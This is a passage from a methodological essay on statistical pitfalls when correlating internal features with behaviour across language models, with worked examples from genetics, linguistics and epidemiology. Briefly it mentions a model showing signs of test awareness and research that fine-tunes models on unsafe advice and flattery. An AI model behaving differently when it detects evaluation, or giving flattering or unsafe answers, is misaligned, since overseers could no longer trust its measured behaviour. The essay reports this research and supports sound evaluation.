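independent models. The two intraclass correlations are multiplied because a family creates a misleading cluster only if its members resemble one another in both quantities. For two families of seven with a product of 0.5, the effective number is 14/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 3.5. The study has eight Qwen and six Llama models, and a version of the formula for unequal families gives 3.4.

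| Product of the two intraclass correlations | Effective number of models | Approximate 95% interval for 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.23 to 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.01 to 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | −0.38 to 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | −0.97 to 1.00 |

The formula for the interval is unreliable with so few models, but almost any correlation would be possible, as the last row shows. A product of only 0.1, which requires intraclass correlations of about 0.32 each, is enough to bring the lower limit close to zero. Adding more models from the same families would help little. With a product of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models from two families would supply no more evidence than four independent models, whereas 14 models from seven families would supply about as much as nine.

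The true product in this study may be well below 0.5. The instruct models' average slopes are 1.03 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama, a small gap compared with the range within each family. But two families are too few to estimate an intraclass correlation with any confidence.

A low product also wouldn't settle whether the relationship holds in other families. Suppose that amplification rises by 1.0 per unit of geometry in one family and by 1.4 in the other. A 95% interval for the average over all families, calculated from these two slopes, runs from −1.3 to 3.7. If a third family had a slope of 1.2, the interval would narrow to between 0.7 and 1.7. The varying slopes in *INCLUDE-2.0* allow for such differences between families. Hsu and colleagues accept that their intervals don't establish that the result generalises to unrelated families.

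### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor used data on 350 cultures to argue that customs of marriage and descent change in a regular order as societies become more complex. Francis Galton objected that some of the cultures might have inherited their customs from a common ancestor or borrowed them from neighbours. Those cultures would then be partly copies of one another, so the data would supply fewer than 350 independent pieces of evidence.

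Linguists have the same problem with related languages. Jäger examined whether languages that put grammatical markers at the front of words also put words like "in" and "on" before the noun (prepositions) rather than after it (postpositions). Among the 422 languages studied, 92 per cent of the strongly prefixing ones use prepositions, compared with 21 per cent of the strongly suffixing ones. Jäger used three methods to estimate this correlation and the correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds.

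| Method | Prefixes and prepositions | Speakers and sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Treating languages as independent | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) |
| Across families | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) |
| Within families | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Changes along a family tree | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

Prefixes and prepositions are clearly correlated across families, but the data barely constrain the correlation within families, because related languages seldom differ much in either feature. The regression in the third row treats all members of a family as equally closely related, so Spanish is as close to Greek as to Portuguese. Using a family tree with branch lengths gave a much narrower interval and showed a positive correlation within families. The same method found no sign that the number of speakers and the number of sounds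 change together.

Jäger concludes that the absence of joint change "essentially excludes" a direct causal link between speakers and sounds. That seems too strong, since populations can grow quickly and a slow effect on sounds might not show up along short branches. But treating the languages as independent gave a clearly positive correlation in both cases, and only one of those correlations remained within families.

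Linguists also disagree about whether such correlations are the same in every family. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) describes a study in which Dunn and colleagues tested eight word-order features in four large families and found almost no agreement between the families. Dunn and colleagues concluded that each family follows its own rules. Jäger and Wahle compared one set of rules for all families with a separate set for each, using 1,626 languages from 175 lineages. In preliminary simulations, separate rules made families differ from one another much more than real families do, although this result depends on what the simulations assume about rates of change. Two model families are too few to address the equivalent question about models.

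### Comparing changes instead of values

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution in 1985, called independent contrasts. Two related species may resemble each other in many ways, but the difference between them arose only after they separated. It is therefore independent of the difference between another pair that separated elsewhere on the tree. Applied to models, the method works like this:

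1. Take the two most closely related models and subtract one's feature and behaviour scores from the other's.
2. Divide both differences by the square root of the total length of the two branches, because models that have developed separately for longer should differ more.
3. Replace the pair with an average that stands in for their common ancestor, and lengthen its branch slightly because the average is only an estimate.
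4. Repeat until one point remains. With n models, this gives n − 1 contrasts.

Suppose two models in family P have feature scores of 1 and 2 and behaviour rates of 12 and 8 per cent, respectively, while two in family Q have scores of 8 and 9 and rates of 42 and 38 per cent. The correlation across the four models is 0.96. Suppose also that, in the models' family tree, each model's own branch has length 1 and the earlier branch shared by the models in each family has length 12.

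| Contrast | Feature | Behaviour | Feature, scaled | Behaviour, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within P | 1 | −4 | 0.7 | −2.8 |
| Within Q | 1 | −4 | 0.7 | −2.8 |
| Q average minus P average | 7 | 30 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

The correlation of the scaled contrasts is 0.35, calculated around zero rather than around their mean because the order of subtraction is arbitrary. The correlation of 0.96 came from a single difference between two families. In both of the other contrasts, behaviour fell as the feature rose.

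Hsu and colleagues' data include seven pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the instruct model of the same size developed from it. Tuning raised amplification by 0.22 on average. It raised the geometry score by an average of 0.46 in the three largest pairs but 0.02 in the four smaller ones. If stronger geometry produced amplification, amplification should have risen mainly in the large pairs. It rose by 0.35 in Llama 8B and 0.25 in Qwen 14B, but it also rose by an average of 0.19 in the other five pairs, four of which had almost no change in geometry. This is much weaker support for a link than the correlation of 0.68 suggests.

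Felsenstein's method assumes that characteristics drift at random along each branch, which poorly describes how companies develop models. Developers deliberately make the same changes on many branches. Models are also trained on the outputs of other families, as Olmo was on DeepSeek's. Such training is equivalent to the borrowing that concerned Galton, and a tree can't represent it.

### Reconstructing the family tree

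Names and developers don't always show which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for common ancestry that uses the models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, and two separately trained models should have unrelated orders. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the matches tend to fall in the same positions, the models have a common origin. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It also detected the ancestry of a model that its developers had trained on another 750 billion tokens.

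A more flexible version of the test traced the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to specific layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had cut down to make the smaller models. Meta released the 1B and 3B sizes only as Llama 3.2, so the six Llama models in the questionnaire study probably all come from one original training run.

Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random numbers, even if they learned from the same text or one learned from the other's answers. Methods that compare outputs can detect these other links. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) treat prompts as genes and models' continuations as variants of those genes. They sampled 32 short continuations of each of 128 texts, measured how often two models continued a text in the same way, and built a tree using a method from genetics. With 111 open and 45 closed models, the tree mostly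 separated the known families, but it mixed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different developers but learned from versions of the same web crawl. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from models' behaviour, which largely recovers the order in which the models appeared without using their release dates.

A researcher could take branch lengths for independent contrasts from such a tree, but should build it from prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. Otherwise the tree may partly reflect that behaviour, and adjusting for the tree would remove part of a real relationship. Jäger avoided this by building the language tree from vocabulary and using it to study grammar.

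### Similar mistakes from different developers

Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, as did sharing an architecture. On another leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated a connection between them.

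More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds it stronger among instruction-tuned models. The three models that account for most of the questionnaire result are large and instruction-tuned, so they may be alike in many ways besides geometry.

Similar mistakes do the most harm when someone combines several models' answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to panels of models that judge other models' answers.

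These figures can't serve directly as ρ in the formula for the effective number of models. If all the models resembled one another equally, the resemblance would shift every point on the graph together and leave the correlation unchanged. Misleading clusters form when some models resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Resemblance among all current models still matters for forecasting, because a forecast might fail for a future model built differently.

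Studies of pairs of models need particular care because pairs that share a model are not independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs, with each model appearing in 37 of them. They calculated most of their uncertainty intervals for single benchmarks by resampling models instead of pairs. This avoids treating the 703 pairs as independent, but it still treats models from the same family as independent. They also found little diversity among the 38 models, which came from 20 providers.

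### Choices that multiply the tests

With so few models, small decisions about the analysis can change the result. Hsu and colleagues chose each model's layer after seeing which gave good geometry scores. When they used the layer nearest to 60 per cent of the way through each network, the scores changed by only 0.035 on average. But they fell much more for two of the three models that matter most, from 0.66 to 0.51 for Qwen 14B Instruct and from 0.42 to 0.29 for Qwen 7B Instruct.

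A researcher could also use the selected layer or the fixed one, measure geometry by a correlation or a slope, take the model's most probable answer or its average answer, and analyse all the models, only the instruct models or only the base models. These choices give 24 possible correlations. If nothing were related and the 24 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 71 per cent. The real chance is lower because the analyses overlap. A strict correction for 24 tests would require a p-value of about 0.002, which the main result of 0.008 doesn't meet, but this is too severe for overlapping tests.

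Highlighting the subset of models with the stronger correlation also exaggerates the relationship. If the true correlation were 0.68 among both the instruct and the base models, the larger of the two estimates would typically be about 0.80 by chance.

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing the layer, measure and subset before looking at the behaviour. Alternatively, they can shuffle the behaviour scores among the models and repeat the whole search after each shuffle, as in the earlier correction for picking the best layer.

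### Influence checks and shuffles that respect families

Leaving out one model at a time shows whether a single model produces the correlation. In the questionnaire study, the correlation stays between 0.58 and 0.74, and removing Qwen 14B Instruct changes it most. This suggests that the correlation doesn't depend on any one model, but the test can't detect whether it depends on a group of three similar models, because two of them always remain.

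Leaving out whole families is a stricter check. Because scores within a family are often alike, Yax and colleagues used this check when they predicted benchmark scores from their measure of relatedness. They fitted the prediction on all families but one and tested it on the one left out. The average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.68. To check that the method did more than tell high-scoring families from low-scoring ones, they also calculated the correlation within each family, which averaged 0.64. With only two families, leaving one out means studying the other alone. The large instruct models have the strongest geometry and amplification in both Qwen and Llama, which mildly supports the result, but the difference in size could explain this pattern in both families.

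A permutation test should shuffle only what would be interchangeable if the feature and the behaviour were unrelated. Shuffling all 14 models freely ignores both family and size. Shuffling whole families is safer, but two families can be arranged in only two ways, so the p-value can never be below 0.5. At least four families are needed for a p-value below 0.05, since four can be arranged in 24 ways. (Resck and colleagues' shuffling of eight languages follows the same logic.)

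Another option is to swap the geometry scores of the base and instruct versions within each of the seven pairs, which holds size and original training fixed. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. But tuning could raise both geometry and amplification without any direct link between them, and the test would still give a low p-value. Shuffling the seven changes among the pairs would remove tuning's average effect, but then size could explain why some pairs changed more than others. With these 14 models, no shuffle rules out both tuning and size as explanations.

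### Why more prompts cannot replace more models

Extra prompts make each model's average more precise, but they don't add points to the graph. Suppose the models' true rates of some behaviour scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and single yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation of 50. With 1,000 prompts per model, the noise in each average is 1.6 points and the total scatter is 5.2. With a million prompts per model, the total scatter only falls to 5.0, so the margin of error for the line narrows by less than 5 per cent. Doubling the number of models from 14 to 28 would narrow it by about 29 per cent, if the new models covered a similar range and were unrelated to the old ones.

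Hsu and colleagues measured the individual models fairly well. The 95% interval for Qwen 14B Instruct's slope is 1.32 to 1.66, and removing any one student moves the slope by at most about 0.03. Testing ten times as many students would give better estimates, but still only for the same 14 models from the same two families.

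## Questions for which comparing models is the right evidence

Running more prompts through one model can't answer some questions about whole models, such as why Olmo3-32B showed signs of test awareness so much more often than Nemotron3-49B, or how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. Trying to answer such questions from what happens inside a single model is the reverse of the ecological fallacy and can be just as misleading.

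### Causes of cases and causes of rates

The reverse mistake is to analyse a relationship among individuals and then draw a conclusion about groups. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for health researchers, calls this the atomistic fallacy. Within each model in the earlier three-model example, behaviour fell by one point for each additional unit of the feature. Someone who knew only this would expect model C, whose average feature strength is 6 units above model A's, to show 6 points less of the behaviour than model A, but it shows 6 points more.

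In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) separated the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of a population's rate. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, people with lung cancer would differ from people without it in inherited susceptibility but not in how much they smoked, so researchers who compared them would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease. Rose also compared the blood pressure of Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. It varied by about the same amount within each group, perhaps for much the same reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. A complete explanation of why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another could still fail to explain why the two distributions differed.

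A cause can strongly affect a group's rate of disease while explaining little of the variation between individuals. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's commentary on Rose's paper, gives figures from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7 per cent of the individual variance in lung cancer mortality, because most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95 per cent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

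Schwartz (1994), in *The fallacy of the ecological fallacy*, accepts that correlations among groups and among individuals often differ, but argues that drawing conclusions across levels is a general problem of validity that affects studies of individuals as well as studies of groups. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, go further and argue that group data can sometimes give better evidence about individuals than individual data can. For example, cyclists who choose to wear helmets may also ride more carefully, which confounds a comparison of individual cyclists. A law that makes helmets compulsory changes who wears one for a reason unrelated to carefulness.

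Such a law works as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the exposure, isn't confounded with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the exposure. The last condition is easy to violate. Surveys suggested that Australia's helmet law mainly discouraged cycling, which could reduce injuries even if helmets don't protect anyone.

Comparing models on the same prompts removes a source of confounding that affects comparisons between prompts. Within one model, a "this is a test" feature might correlate with refusals across prompts just because dangerous requests tend to sound like tests. If every model receives the same prompts, the mix of requests can't explain why one model refuses more than another. Training can still confound the comparison, because it can affect both the feature and the refusal rate.

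### A feature that hardly varies inside any model

Suppose that in every model, each unit of a feature's strength causes a rise of 10 percentage points in the rate of some behaviour. Training sets the feature's strength, and prompts barely change it, with a standard deviation across prompts of only 0.1.

| Model | Average feature strength | Behaviour rate | Within-model correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
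| A | 1 | 10% | 0.03 |
| B | 3 | 30% | 0.02 |
| C | 5 | 50% | 0.02 |

The feature accounts for the entire 40-point gap between A and C. But within model C, a prompt one standard deviation above average on the feature raises the chance of the behaviour only from 50 to 51 per cent, which is a correlation of about 0.02. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a correlation that small is about 0.03, so a researcher who studied only C would probably report no relationship. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 20,000 prompts.

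The slope, reported with its confidence interval, is less misleading than the correlation. With 1,000 prompts in C, the slope's standard error is about 16 points per unit, so even an estimate equal to the true slope of 10 would have a 95% interval from about −21 to 41. An interval that wide doesn't rule out a large effect, whereas a correlation of 0.02 looks like evidence that the feature is unimportant.

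A researcher can write different prompts, whereas Rose could not give half of Scotland different water. If more varied prompts raised the feature's standard deviation in C to 1, the correlation would rise to about 0.2, and 200 prompts would usually be enough to detect it. Varying the prompts won't help if training has fixed the feature so firmly that no prompt changes it. Some properties, such as the number of layers or the average of a statistic over all the neurons, have only one value per model, so they can't have a within-model correlation.

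The table doesn't establish that the feature is the cause. The invented developer's safety training could produce the same three averages even if the feature did nothing. Comparing models can identify a candidate explanation that a within-model study would miss, just as Resck and colleagues' comparison of languages pointed to missing knowledge, but testing that explanation requires an experiment.

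### Forecasting an untested model

A correlation need not be causal to support a forecast, but it has to hold for the new model. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) show how much harder it is to forecast a new model's behaviour than to fit a line to models already measured. They fine-tuned five models on bad answers in a single subject, such as unsafe medical advice or excessive flattery about legal questions, then measured how often each model gave that kind of answer in the same subject and in others. Both measurements are of behaviour rather than an internal feature, but the forecasting problem is the same.

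They converted each rate to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Rates of 16, 50 and 84 per cent have probits of about −1, 0 and 1. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, they fitted one straight line through the probits of all the models, and every line explained at least 90 per cent of the variance. When they left one model out of the fit and used the line to predict that model's results, the median share explained was 94 per cent for flattery but only 67 per cent for unsafe advice. Two of the five models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, so a prediction for either could still draw on data from the other.

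One exception was OLMo-3-7B, where the slope was 0.16 with training on extreme sports and testing on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models. The slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. With training on medicine and testing on do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions and 16 per cent of do-it-yourself questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84 per cent, a slope of 0.63 predicts a do-it-yourself rate of 36 per cent, and a slope of 0.37 predicts 26 per cent. A developer could therefore make the forecast wrong by training different layers, and the medical rate wouldn't reveal the change.

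A strict test uses a family that played no part in building the forecast:

1. Leave out one family at a time, fit the forecast on the others, and use the results to choose a method.
2. Fix the method and record its predictions for a family that nobody has used so far.
3. Only then measure the behaviour in that family.
4. If the forecast fails and leads to a new method, test the new method on yet another family.

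Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) followed this procedure in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* to predict how a checkpoint's abilities would change with further training. As predictors, they used the checkpoint's responses to four short, standard bouts of training, each on a separate copy. They developed two methods on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, then recorded their predictions for GLM-4-9B before looking at its results. The methods reduced the mean squared error by 72 and 78 per cent compared with a forecast from current test scores alone.

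Yet the method with the smaller error also got the direction of one relationship, involving science, wrong at all 27 GLM checkpoints. Liu and colleagues responded with a rule for choosing between the methods, based only on the three original families, and tested it on a second unused family, Granite-3.1-8B. The rule's typical error was 0.55, compared with 1.17 for test scores alone, but the simpler of the two original methods did equally well, so the rule added nothing there. Two unused families are a small sample, but testing on them revealed a reversal that an average over the original families could have hidden.

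Other forecasts fail this test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an attempt to predict where a model is most vulnerable. The predictions scored 41.7 per cent with data from the model's own family and 30.5 per cent, worse than the baseline, without it.

Forecasts for new models also tend to extend the line beyond the data, because the next model is often larger or more heavily trained than any before it. If a line through n models has a typical scatter of s, the 95% margin of error for a new model with feature strength x is

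t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S),

where x̄ is the average feature strength of the n models, S is the sum of their squared deviations from it, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. Suppose that the invented developer's four models, with feature strengths of 1 to 4, scattered around their line by 3 percentage points. With four models, t is 4.3. The margin would be 14 points for a new model in the middle of the range and 20 points for one with a feature strength of 5. Even these margins assume that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones and that the line stays straight.

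### When developers act on the measure

A developer who trusts a correlation may use it to choose among finished models or to train new models to score well. The correlation must meet very different requirements for these two uses.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the highest feature strength, hoping for more of some desirable behaviour. If the correlation among such checkpoints is 0.68, the chosen one will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average in feature strength and about 1.3 above average in the behaviour. This works even if a common cause produces the correlation, because choosing a checkpoint doesn't change how that checkpoint was produced. But the correlation has to hold among the developer's own checkpoints. The correlation across published models of many sizes and families may be much higher.

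Choosing in this way also makes released models more alike. If this cut the standard deviation of feature strength to a third of its original value, a correlation of 0.68 among released models would fall to about 0.30, even if the slope stayed the same. Researchers who repeated the original study might wrongly conclude that the relationship had disappeared.

Training a model to score well on the measure is riskier. If the invented developer raised the feature directly, for example, the score would rise but the model would refuse no more often. People often call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. After such training, the forecast holds only if the feature has a causal effect on the behaviour and the training changed the feature itself, instead of finding another way to raise the probe's score.

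### Changing training and holding the rest fixed

A researcher can test a causal claim about whole models by making models that differ in only one respect. The earlier comparisons of base and instruct models only partly did this, because instruction tuning changes many features at once. Checkpoints from a single training run have more in common, but any two things that develop at the same stage of training will correlate, even if neither causes the other.

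A seed determines the random numbers used in training, including the starting weights. Training 20 networks with the same recipe but different seeds shows how much the feature and the behaviour vary by chance. If a researcher then changes one part of the recipe and trains another 20, the difference between the two groups is an effect of that change. Attributing the effect to the feature also requires that the change affect the behaviour only through the feature, a condition the helmet law failed.

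One way to aim at a feature is to add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used this method to study class selectivity in networks that classify images. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more to one class, such as cats, than to others. Their index is

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two).

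A unit whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5. Many researchers had treated selective units as important for understanding how networks work, but the evidence that selectivity helps performance was conflicting. Some studies had found that networks with more selective units did worse on new images. Others had removed single units, but this can't show whether a network needs to learn selectivity, because the network was trained with the unit in place and other units may do the same job.

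Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded the network's average selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting of its weight. In ResNet18, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent, with margins of error below 0.2 points. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as without a penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and a high setting lowered it to about 25 per cent. In ResNet20, on an easier task, reducing selectivity about 20-fold lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent.

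The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units, where the index wouldn't detect it. So the researchers searched for the most selective combinations, and found that these were also less selective when the penalty was stronger.

The results are better evidence that networks can do without selective units than that selectivity does harm. If a network classifies well with almost no selectivity, then selectivity is not necessary, whatever else the penalty changed. The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to reduced selectivity, because a penalty on activations could improve accuracy in other ways.

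### Two ways to raise shape bias

A network has a shape bias if it goes by an object's outline more than its surface texture. Researchers measure it with altered images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues found that training on images repainted in the style of various artworks increased shape bias and also made networks more robust to noise, blur and similar corruptions. Many people concluded that shape bias causes robustness. But the repainting might cause both:

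shape bias ← repainted images → robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these explanations by increasing shape bias in another way. They trained networks on edge maps, which look like line drawings and contain almost no texture. They also repainted the edge maps and blended the results with the original photographs. All the networks had the same architecture, were trained partly on ordinary photographs, and classified about 87 per cent of clean images correctly.

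| Main training images | Classified by shape, of 100 conflicting images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

The first two rows reproduce the original finding. Training on edge maps raised shape bias further but left the network slightly less robust than one trained on photographs. Across all six rows, the correlation between shape bias and robustness is −0.04. The four networks trained on repainted images average 75 per cent on corrupted images, compared with 63 per cent for the other two.

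Edge maps look so unlike photographs that training on them might harm robustness for another reason, which could hide a benefit from shape bias. The network in the last row partly avoids this objection, because it is the most robust of the six but has less shape bias than four of the others. High shape bias is therefore unnecessary for robustness, although it might still help a little. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that shape bias is mostly a by-product of the repainting, and they found similar results with more classes and other architectures.

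### Induction heads and learning from context

Language models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones because they can use what came before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. They suspected that it came mainly from induction heads, which are a kind of attention head, the part of a layer that fetches information from earlier tokens. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

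Olsson and colleagues' first evidence was a correlation over training in 34 models. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about one and a half times the probability. Induction heads appeared during the same period of training. Olsson and colleagues noted that both changes might have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers, which would also make many other mechanisms possible.

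They then changed the architecture. An induction head has to find the token that came after the previous "Mrs", so each token needs a record of the one before it. Normally, a head in an earlier layer provides this record, which is why one-layer models can't form induction heads. A head decides where to look by comparing tokens' "keys", and the researchers let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

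new key = w × (this token's key) + (1 − w) × (previous token's key).

The model learns the weight w, between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. If the cause were the ability to combine layers, a one-layer model shouldn't have gained anything. But the mixed keys may help with more than induction, and the largest effects were in small models. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

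A more recent experiment changes the training instead. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, distinguish between tasks whose answers a model can copy from the prompt and "abstractive" tasks, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text from the same starting weights. For one of them, called Hapax, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the context, since the model could have predicted that token by copying. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens and removed most of the reward for learning to copy.

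In the standard model, 12 of the 128 attention heads scored above 80 per cent for finding the right token to copy, compared with only one in Hapax. A control model, for which the researchers dropped the same number of tokens at random, shows that this wasn't just because Hapax had less to learn from. After 5,000 steps, the standard model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, the control 93.5 per cent and Hapax 13.3 per cent.

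Yet Hapax learned abstractive tasks at about the same stage of training as the standard model. Its accuracy averaged 19.5 per cent over 34 tasks, against 20.6 per cent for the standard model. When the examples in the prompt never contained the correct answer, Hapax did better, with 22.1 against 15.1 per cent. So abstractive learning doesn't depend on the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads, even though the two usually develop together. Induction heads may still play a part, because some weaker ones remained. The main comparison used one seed per condition, but two further seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

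Şahin and colleagues' results are compatible with the earlier experiment, since Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning over all kinds of text, much of which is repetitive. But the new results show how a measure can fail when training changes. In the standard model, the measure, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, improves suddenly early in training. In Hapax it gets worse as training continues, while accuracy on abstractive tasks rises, so anyone who used it to forecast abstractive learning there would have predicted a decline.

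## What changing a feature inside a model adds

A researcher can test a feature by running a trained model twice on the same prompt and altering some of its activations in one of the runs. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the answers comes from the alteration. This directly tests whether the feature affects behaviour within that model. It is also faster than training new models, and a new training recipe usually changes more than the feature. Running the test on two models can show that they use the same feature differently, which a correlation between models can't show.

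### Steering, ablation and patching

With activations x, a direction v and a dose α, steering is the change

x → x + αv.

If changing a feature at one layer changes a model's answers, the experiment shows that intervening at that layer can affect the behaviour. It doesn't show that the feature affects the behaviour on ordinary prompts. Similarly, opening a window would cool a room, but that doesn't explain why the room is colder today than yesterday if the window stayed shut on both days.

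If v has length 1, ablating it is the change

x → x − (x·v)v.

If changing a feature inside a model changes the model's behaviour, the model needed that feature to produce the original behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same, either the model doesn't use the feature or another part of the network can have the same effect.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with ones recorded in another. Suppose a model labels "The city of Bokaro is in India" true and "The city of Bokaro is in China" false. A researcher can record the activations at one layer and token in the first run and insert them at the same place in the second. If the model now answers "true", the difference between the two statements reaches the answer through that place, though an earlier layer may have computed the difference.

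Ablation can show that a model barely depends on something a probe can read. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Across 14 models, linear CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The 0.875 is unimpressive by itself, because width inflates linear CKA and even untrained networks scored 0.864. But width can't explain the drop, since a model's layers all have the same width. The models seem to differ more in how they turn problems into answers than in how they encode them. A low CKA doesn't prove that they reason differently, though, because two networks could take the same steps with differently arranged activations.

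Usama and Chang then trained probes to predict correctness in one model and applied them to another. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes used changed 1.5 per cent of answers in a first test, which had only five problems that all 14 models had solved. It changed 5.5 per cent in a second test, on 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. Usama and Chang conclude that the shared signal accompanies correct answers but does little to produce them. That may be true, but the probes beat guessing by only about three percentage points, so they captured little of what separates right answers from wrong ones, and removing the directions they used is a weak test of the conclusion.

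### Random directions, natural doses and general damage

Almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes, so a researcher has to compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, steered models along a direction for whether someone sharing their work wants recognition or criticism. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering towards criticism produced feedback in 14 more replies, out of 24, than steering towards recognition did. The largest difference produced by any of 48 random directions was 13, so the chosen direction passed narrowly. A similar direction, for whether someone wants comfort or practical help, failed because it changed 6 replies, while one random direction changed 19.

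Random directions are also essential for interpreting *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, by Lin, Du and colleagues (2026). They extracted directions for six emotions from descriptions of real events, then used them to steer small models during seven games about cooperation, bargaining and bidding. When Llama-3.2-1B wrote out its reasoning, emotion steering moved its decisions by an average of 39 per cent of the possible range, compared with 40 per cent for random steering. In all 23 models tested this way, random directions had a slightly larger effect than emotion directions.

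The emotions differed from random directions in which way they moved decisions. In Llama-3.2-1B, emotions shifted decisions towards the choices that studies of people predict by an average of 6.3 per cent of the range, compared with 0.6 per cent for random directions. Only this much smaller shift towards the predicted choices is evidence of an emotional effect, and in Gemma-3 4B the emotions produced no such shift on average.

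Activations naturally vary much more along some directions than others, so a step of a given length may be ordinary along one direction and extreme along another. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) therefore compared steering along a chosen direction with two sets of controls. One set moved the activations by the same length, and the other by the same number of standard deviations of their natural variation. Laubrock also steered along the direction that each model's own answers followed, which should work. This beat the equal-length controls in 21 of 25 tests, but beat the controls matched on standard deviations in only 16. Where even this direction fails, a null result for another direction is weak evidence that the other direction has no effect.

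The change to a feature should also be small enough to stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce. In Laubrock's tests on authorship, between 48 and 77 per cent of texts stayed inside that range after steering by two standard deviations, and between 60 and 94 per cent did after steering by one.

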